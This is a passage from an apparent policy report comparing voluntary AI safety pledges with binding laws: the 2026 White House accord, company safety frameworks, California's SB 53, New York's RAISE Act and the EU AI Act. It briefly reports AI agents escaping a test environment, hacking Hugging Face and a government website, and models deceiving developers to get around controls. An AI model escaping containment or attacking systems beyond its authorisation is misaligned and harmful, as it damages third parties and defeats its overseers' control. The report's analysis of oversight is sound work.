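Wang and colleagues' three recommendations are a stricter test of the accord, because they already set out how governments could improve on the 2023 text. They call for commitments that are precise, that fit the companies making them, and that the public can verify. The accord does better on fit, since it covers six companies that develop frontier models, whereas the 2023 commitments also covered software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. It is only partly more precise, because it gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what companies must monitor but still lacks a full definition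 of the "key areas", according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the December meeting. It also sets no date by which auditors must finish and has no agreed standard for who counts as an auditor. Avani Desai asks who audits the auditors in an opinion article (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*), though her company sells AI audits and would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation.

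The accord fails on public verification because auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish their findings. The 2023 commitments were stronger in this respect, because companies at least had to publish facts about their models.

There is also evidence for the unfavourable reading. Five of the accord's six signatories had signed the 2023 commitments, which remain in effect by their own terms because no federal regulation has replaced them. The administration could have begun by asking those five what they had done. Wang and colleagues found that no mechanism existed to monitor the 2023 promises, and the checks that followed came from academics and journalists. The accord's four layers omit several of the old promises, including labels for AI-made content, rewards for reporting flaws and the protection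 of model weights, on which companies had scored worst. In 2023 companies also promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and only Google and Inflection could show that they had. The accord repeats this wording, with companies promising to "empower an internal team" to make sure that their controls work.

Each pledge reflects the latest concern more than it builds on the previous pledge. In 2023, when people worried that chatbots and image generators would spread disinformation, companies promised to label AI-made content. By September 2026, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and another had hacked an Australian government website during testing, according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026). The 2026 accord therefore requires companies to ensure that their models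 do not hack systems in unintended ways, which the 2023 commitments addressed only through tests of cyber capabilities. If this pattern continues, promises will lose attention once their subjects leave the news, whether or not companies have kept them.

The origin of the accord fits this explanation too. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that governments still make the decisive choices in international AI forums, even when companies take part. In Washington a company took the lead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, circulated a draft and won the support of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who helped to gather signatures. Officials helped to shape the text before the lunch. Zuckerberg called the result "a start", three years after the Biden White House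 had called the 2023 commitments "a critical step".

Binding rules may have influenced the accord more than the accord has influenced them so far. State and federal drafts already required internal controls and outside audits, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Companies may have preferred to promise voluntarily what legislators were about to demand. In that case, soft law would have borrowed from proposed hard law, which is the reverse of the baseline hypothesis. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress remains deadlocked and the president opposes federal legislation.

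It is also unclear who would act if a company broke its word. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that the president said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." Unlike nuclear operators, the AI companies have no regulator to turn to for backing. LaCasse reports that the consequences of missing the new deadlines are unknown. Of the five steps the companies agreed to in December, only the roadmap has to be announced, so outsiders may not learn whether a company has hired its auditor unless the company or the White House tells them.

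## Company safety frameworks and the state laws built on them

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, frontier AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework stating the conditions under which they would stop building a model. The frameworks differ greatly in strength, and some companies have since loosened theirs. In 2025 California and New York passed laws that require the largest developers to have and follow such a framework.

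### The promise made in Seoul

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory had to publish its safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk from a model would become intolerable unless the company reduced it. It also had to explain how the company chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and describe the company's safeguards. If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

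Suppose a company will not tolerate a model that can guide someone without scientific training through making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company adds filters to block such requests, then asks testers to get past them. If the testers fail, the company may release the model. If they keep succeeding and no other safeguard works, the company has to withhold the model and, in the extreme case, stop developing it.

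The governments let companies set the thresholds, with input from the companies' home governments "as appropriate". A company may also change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. The text repeats all eight subjects of the 2023 White House commitments as current best practice, so a company that signed both made those promises twice.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit SaferAI, found frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six others had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung, which signed in May 2024, appear in neither list.

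The timing is some evidence that the promise had an effect. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts the same 12 companies and reports that more than half announced their frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. The promise had a date and a public list of signatories, which made it easy to check, and some companies probably published because of it. The EU was also drafting a code of practice that would call for frameworks, which gave companies another reason to publish.

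Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments and have not published frameworks, but they did sign a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe it as a promise to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. The two companies may have preferred the Chinese pledge because it did not require publication, or simply because it was domestic. DeepSeek's reported tests also show that a company without a framework may still do some of what a framework would require.

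### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four headings of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 per cent on one it fulfils perfectly. Firm commitments, such as "we will", score higher than tentative ones, such as "we may consider". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

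Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. The criteria require much more than the Seoul text does, so the median does not mean that the typical company kept 18 per cent of its Seoul promise. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an aspirational benchmark and point out that the older industries developed their practices over decades.

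To find out what companies could achieve now, the researchers calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the highest scores any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose there were two companies and two criteria, outside audits and having a risk officer. One company scores 75 for audits and 0 for the risk officer, an average of 37.5. The other scores 10 and 90, an average of 50. The peer ceiling is the average of 75 and 90, or 82.5, which either company could reach by copying the other's better clause. For the real frameworks, the ceiling is 54 per cent.

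| Subject | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling | Median as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% | 34% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% | 44% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% | 39% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% | 27% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% | 33% |

The median company is only a third of the way to the ceiling, and even Anthropic is less than two-thirds of the way. This suggests that the frameworks are not converging upward, because the median would approach the ceiling if companies were copying one another's best clauses.

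The gap is widest in governance, although this should be the easiest area to copy from other industries, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. G42, of the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for its risk committee, while Meta scored 25 per cent, Amazon 10 per cent and the other nine companies zero. Even the best scores for risk analysis are low, possibly because nobody yet has good methods for it.

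The ceiling has weaknesses as a yardstick. It takes the highest of 12 scores on each criterion, so any overgenerous score tends to raise it. Companies outside the five leading developers hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and they may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. SaferAI itself helped G42 write its framework.

### Clear procedures, vague thresholds

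The Seoul text requires thresholds whose breach can be assessed, but the company frameworks are weak on this point. They often state who will decide whether to develop or release a model, but not what would make the decision-makers stop. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent for setting out how they make that decision, but all 12 scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without stating what would count, and most promised to pause only in terms such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

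Like Wang and colleagues' scores for the 2023 White House commitments, these scores measure what companies published rather than what they did. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. The ranking also depends on the evidence used. Meta scored 21 per cent in this study and Google DeepMind 20, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20.

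Several companies have written rules that make their own standards depend on their competitors'. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous outcome, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival's model is equally dangerous. Google DeepMind's rules let it justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk to what competitors have already created. This is a form of regulatory competition in which one company's lower standard can allow others to lower theirs.

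### What companies removed

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. The final version, in August, left both to its discretion. It also dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability.

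Google DeepMind's earlier framework defined one threshold as a model that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version compares the acceleration only with "historical rates", which leaves much more room for argument. The earlier version also named the three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions, while the new one refers to an "appropriate governance function".

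Some of these changes may have corrected rules that worked badly, and a company can strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public text. But the Seoul commitments allow changes only if companies explain them, so an unexplained revision falls short of the pledge. The researchers listed only the commitments that weakened, so their examples do not show that either framework became weaker overall.

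Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, removed the company's commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with giving extensive public reasons for the change, in contrast with the unexplained revisions.

Anthropic had already made a similar argument in the previous version, writing that it might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". By this reasoning, a company that stops alone gives up its position while the public faces almost the same danger from other companies. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

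Critics reply that a promise to stop means little if it lapses when rivals continue, since that is when commercial pressure is strongest. Some researchers whom Stelling and colleagues cite fear that such provisions could lead all companies to weaken their standards together. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited the February decision, and the signatories accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, but companies that set their own thresholds can include one.

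### California's SB 53

California was the first state to turn the promise into a legal duty. The governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects.

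The origin of this duty is clearer than that of the European deforestation rules. Legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law's baseline is this shared practice rather than one particular text, since legislators did not name the Seoul commitments and some companies had frameworks before the summit.

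| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one | Publish one and comply with it |
| Thresholds | Set them, explain them and give examples | Describe how the company defines and assesses them |
| Safeguards | Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds | Describe how the company applies them |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy if risks stay above the thresholds | No equivalent |
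| Outside assessors | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | Describe how the company uses them, and summarise their part in each assessment |
| Changes | Publish the reasons | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

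California's law keeps most of the structure of the voluntary frameworks but not the promise to stop if risks are too high. A company must describe how it reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model, but it may release the model despite those risks. Developers must also report on each new model, and they can do so in a system card or model card, which companies were already publishing.

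Other duties go beyond what most companies had promised. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from models they use internally, and they may not retaliate against certain employees who report dangers. Eight of the 12 companies SaferAI rated had scored 10 per cent or less for protecting staff who speak up.

Legislators softened the bill as it went through the California Legislature. According to a legislative analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept the assessments of internal use out of public view. They also exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

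### New York copies California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill and moved closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to adopt much of California's text and keep several of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

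| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Framework | Describe ten subjects and comply | Describe "in detail" and comply |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
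| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original New York penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier draft also required third-party audits, which the final act omits. The two laws converged mostly because New York loosened its requirements, although it kept shorter deadlines for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeated violations. A developer that follows the stricter rule on each subject can satisfy both states with one framework.

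New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use that power to define "in detail," which could make New York's frameworks more demanding than California's without a new statute.

The federal government may block both laws. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warns that the act could face such a challenge. Zhang and colleagues note that generally only Congress can override such state laws. A comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress in November 2026.

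### A reason to write less

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework but sets almost no minimum for what the company must promise in it. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Suppose a developer releases ten models a year and normally has outsiders test each one first, but expects that no suitable tester will be free in time for two of them. If its framework promises outside tests for every model, the developer could be fined up to $2 million for those two releases. If the framework promises outside tests "where appropriate", the developer would owe nothing. Both wordings satisfy the statute because both describe an approach to using third parties. The developer has eight models tested in either case, but risks a fine only if it makes the clearer promise.

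Responsible Care's duties were vague too, but under SB 53 the company writes the duty itself.

Several rules and incentives discourage weak frameworks. A company that weakens its framework has to publish a justification within 30 days, which would have exposed the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. It is also barred from making materially misleading statements about its compliance. The fine is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company these duties cover, so customers, employees and journalists may matter more, and a company that wants to look responsible to them still has a reason to write a strong framework. The EU's code also sets out what a framework must contain, so a company that has signed it cannot write as little as California would accept.

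The revisions so far do not show which force is stronger. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their safety frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, when they faced no threat of a fine. They may have been preparing for the law, but competition explains the changes just as well.

The most suggestive evidence comes from Anthropic. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. The new framework is shorter, and its name and timing suggest that Anthropic wants regulators to hold the company to it rather than to the older policy. If regulators accept this, Anthropic can leave ambitious promises in the older policy, where the law would not enforce them.

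This arrangement could be good for safety, because it lets a company experiment with strong commitments without risking a fine for each one. SB 53 is probably not why Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause two months later, since the company had already moved its legal duties into another document.

A better test would be to score every framework again with SaferAI's criteria, which the researchers intend to keep fixed. If the law rewards vagueness, scores at companies that SB 53 covers should have fallen since 2025 relative to scores at smaller companies, such as Magic, that it probably doesn't cover. With so few companies, only a large difference would be convincing.

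### Complaints and lawsuits

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. If unclear wording proves to be a good defence, companies will have another reason to write vaguely.

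Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. In his view, a company only has to choose a voluntary safety plan, be honest about it and follow it, "changing it as needed". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not announce a case. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, so the group could not sue under SB 53.

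On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control, then missed signs that its agents had escaped.

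The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only for a fine of up to $1 million when a company breaks its framework, while Bonta also wants a court order to make OpenAI change its conduct. The attack may also fall outside the incidents that SB 53 requires companies to report. Most of these involve death, injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. However, a company can breach the Unfair Competition Law by breaking other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

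OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. It allegedly answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is accurate, the published documents that SB 53 requires did not give the state enough information to understand what had happened.

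Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the companies' warnings. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite the company's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that reads the complaint could reasonably conclude that candour about risk, like a firm promise in a framework, gives its opponents material to use in court.

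## From the EU's ethics guidelines to the AI Act and its code of practice

Unlike California's SB 53, which legislators based on what companies were already doing without naming a particular text, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act names a voluntary text, the 2019 ethics guidelines of an expert group. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies directly to companies in every member state, and to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use what their systems produce.

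The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse in unrelated situations. It imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess loan applications, and lighter transparency duties on chatbots and deepfakes. Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Legislators also took their definition of AI from another voluntary text, the OECD's AI Principles. A later code of practice describes how model developers can comply with the Act.

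### The OECD's definition of AI

The OECD addressed its 2019 principles mainly to governments. The principles call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights, is transparent and secure, and has someone accountable for it. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, all 38 member countries and eight others have signed them. The OECD also had to define "AI system" to show what the principles covered.

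EU legislators could choose between two voluntary definitions of AI, the OECD's and the expert group's. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had offered a third in its 2021 draft of the Act, which defined AI as software made with any technique on an attached list that included ordinary statistical methods. In November 2023 the OECD's members approved a revised definition, and a month later EU negotiators agreed on a final text whose definition closely follows it.

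| Element | Expert group, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Software that people design | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Goal | A complex goal that people give it | Explicit or implicit objectives | Explicit or implicit objectives |
| Method | Perceives its surroundings, interprets data, picks the best action | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs |
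| Result | Action in the physical or digital world | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |

Legislators explained in *Recital 12*, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, that they wanted the definition to be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations", partly to help countries converge. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) cite an OECD memorandum when they explain the wording. The borrowing is therefore much easier to trace than the resemblance between forest certificates and the EU's deforestation rules. But the influence probably ran both ways, since 22 of the EU's 27 members belonged to the OECD in 2023 and had a say in its text.

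The OECD notes, in a separate sentence from its definition of AI, that AI systems vary in their autonomy. EU legislators moved autonomy into the AI Act's definition, and the Commission now treats it as one of the elements a system must have to count as AI.

The definition of an AI system affects which organisations the Act covers. Suppose a bank uses a spreadsheet that approves any loan below four times the applicant's salary. Staff wrote that rule, so under Recital 12 the spreadsheet is not an AI system. A model whose rule was learned from 50,000 past loans is an AI system. The classification is less clear if staff use statistical software once to find the best weights for income and debt, then type those weights into the spreadsheet. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that lobbyists and legislators fought over the definition and that the result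 leaves many questions open.

Without the OECD's revision, the Act might have kept a definition of AI like the one in the 2021 draft, which had already taken some phrases from the OECD's 2019 text. The draft's list of techniques might have brought more conventional software under the law. In this case the voluntary text affected the law's scope, though a definition alone imposes no obligations.

### From requirements to articles

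The Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines set out general principles, then seven requirements for AI systems, then a list of questions that organisations can use to assess themselves. The requirements cover human oversight, safe and reliable technology, data protection, transparency, fair treatment, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

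More than 350 organisations tried out the questions in 2019, and the group published a revised list in July 2020. The trial was the kind of experiment Marchant recommends, because it produced results the group could use. But it collected opinions about the list and did not measure whether anyone's AI systems improved.

In *Recital 27* of the Act, legislators restate all seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" and recommend them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. In *Recital 7* they say that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. The duties are in the Act's articles, where legislators treated the requirements differently.

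| Requirement of the guidelines | Closest duties in the Act | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Article 14: people must be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Kept, but for high-risk systems only |
| Transparency | Articles 12, 13, 50 and 86: logs, instructions, notices and some explanations | Narrowed, with most information going to the organisation that uses the system |
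| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95: voluntary codes. Developers of general-purpose models must also document energy use | Mostly dropped as a duty |

Article 14 matches the guidelines most closely. The guidelines call for people to be able to oversee an AI system and decide when to use it. The article requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person in charge can interpret and disregard the output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. However, the guidelines apply to all AI, while Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which the Commission assumed in 2021 would make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications.

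The transparency requirement changed more. Under the guidelines, anyone whose life an AI system significantly affects should be able to ask for a suitable explanation. The Act splits this requirement among several articles. If a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants, Article 13 requires the developer to give the bank instructions that let its staff interpret the scores. Article 86 gives a rejected applicant a right to an explanation, but only of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The European Parliament added this right to the Commission's draft during the negotiations.

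Almost none of the third requirement became binding. No article obliges the developer of a high-risk system to limit its energy use or to consider its effects on democracy in general. Legislators left such matters to voluntary codes of conduct. The third requirement would also be the hardest to check, and sustainability was already one of the least common principles in the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed.

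### What the Act would have contained anyway

Much of the Act's structure comes from EU product safety law. Since 2008 the EU has had a common framework for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The manufacturer must meet general safety requirements, document how it did so, and put the CE mark on the product. For riskier products, an independent body checks the manufacturer's work. The Act applies nearly the same procedure to high-risk AI, including the mark. Its duties on risk management, technical documentation and accident reporting also have close counterparts in the EU's 2017 rules on medical devices. These parts would probably have looked much the same without the expert group.

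Data protection law accounts for another share. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, already covered privacy and gave people some right to human intervention in automated decisions.

The guidelines most likely influenced the requirements that existing law did not already cover. In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission reported feedback from organisations that had tried the guidelines' assessment list. It said that existing law already reflected several of the requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. All three became articles of the Act. When the Commission published its draft of the Act in 2021, it also wrote that the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the guidelines and their trial.

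This is good evidence that the guidelines served as a baseline, though the Commission had some reason to overstate the link, because a law that hundreds of organisations helped to test looks less like an imposition. Human oversight and transparency were also common in other ethics principles of the period, including the OECD's, so drafters could have found them elsewhere. The guidelines' particular contribution may have been to show which requirements organisations found workable and which the law was missing.

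Legislators wrote the rules on general-purpose models without relying on a guideline. Neither the expert group's text nor the 2021 draft of the Act contained such rules. Member states and the Parliament added them after ChatGPT became popular. The guidelines shaped some of the duties on high-risk systems, but ChatGPT, which the expert group had not foreseen in 2019, prompted one of the Act's most important chapters.

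Golpayegani and colleagues suggest another way that soft law led to hard law. They argue that voluntary texts had limited practical effect because they placed no direct legal obligation on organisations, and that the EU passed the Act in response. If so, the guidelines led to the Act partly because they fell short. But by July 2019, only three months after the group published the guidelines, von der Leyen had already promised AI legislation, so she cannot have waited to see whether organisations would comply.

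### The missing red lines

As soon as the guidelines came out, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), an article in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, had been assigned to draft red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His examples were lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control.

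Metzinger wrote that the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives and other members then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The published text refers to "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger also noted that only four of the 52 members were ethicists, but he still considered the guidelines the best available anywhere. His is one member's account, and those who wanted different wording may have had better reasons than he allows.

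The Act treats each of his three examples differently. It bans social scoring by companies as well as governments, which makes it stricter than the guidelines on this point. The group itself had recommended a ban on mass scoring in a second document, two months after the guidelines. The Act does not cover lethal autonomous weapons because it does not apply to military AI. It does not ban the third example, but developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them.

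The example of social scoring somewhat weakens the charge of ethics washing. If companies hoped a mild voluntary text would prevent a ban, it did not. The example also complicates the baseline hypothesis, because legislators returned to a demand that the voluntary text had softened.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, works differently from the other voluntary texts in the nine cases. Independent experts wrote it after the Act to spell out duties that the Act sets in general terms. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following it. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for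 the few developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm.

The safety chapter contains much of what companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024. A signatory has to write a safety framework, define its own levels of acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. California's legislators left the last of these promises out of SB 53. Signatories must also decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides independent assurance. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist, to further explain this one commitment.

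Signatories can still be investigated and fined, so the code offers less than a safe harbour. They get easier paperwork and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, supervision that focuses on whether they follow the code. The Commission also promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect smaller fines.

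A developer that does not sign the code has the same legal duties and must report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, how it meets them. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the code. It also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

Suppose the code had 40 measures and a developer already carried out 34 of them. If it signed, it would have to add the other six. If it refused, it would have to explain why its own practices satisfied the Act without those six, and it would probably have to answer more questions about the other 34. Refusing makes sense only if the six are expensive or the developer thinks they go beyond the law. Even companies that reject the code must therefore compare their practices with it. The American government went further and accused the Commission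 of forcing American companies to sign.

### Who signed

About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some smaller firms on an earlier version, such as Accexible, are no longer listed. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Commission does not publish which companies have left or why.

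Meta refused to sign the code. An earlier article by Kroet (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. TechInformed reports that xAI criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", and that no Chinese company had signed.

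Meta's choices are some of the best evidence of forum shopping among the AI cases. It rejected a code that a regulator would use to judge it, and a year later its chief executive drafted the White House accord, under which auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. But Meta must still meet the stricter standard, because the Act applies to any model it offers in the EU. By rejecting the code, it gave up only the simpler way of showing compliance.

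xAI's partial signature is harder to interpret. The company accepted the chapter that covers the most serious risks, and the one it avoided on copyright may be the most expensive for a developer that trains on material from the internet. xAI announced its decision at the end of July 2025, and in August it published a safety framework that was weaker in several respects than its earlier draft. Signing the safety chapter evidently did not stop it from loosening its own promises.

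A second code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the time the Act's labelling duties began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The code's subject affects the number of signatories, because many more organisations publish AI-generated content than build general-purpose models, and adding a label costs less than assessing a model for catastrophic risks. The larger number therefore doesn't show that the labelling code is better.

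### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Some developers treated these binding duties much as companies have treated voluntary ones. Developers had to publish a summary of their training content, but many gave only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

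Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

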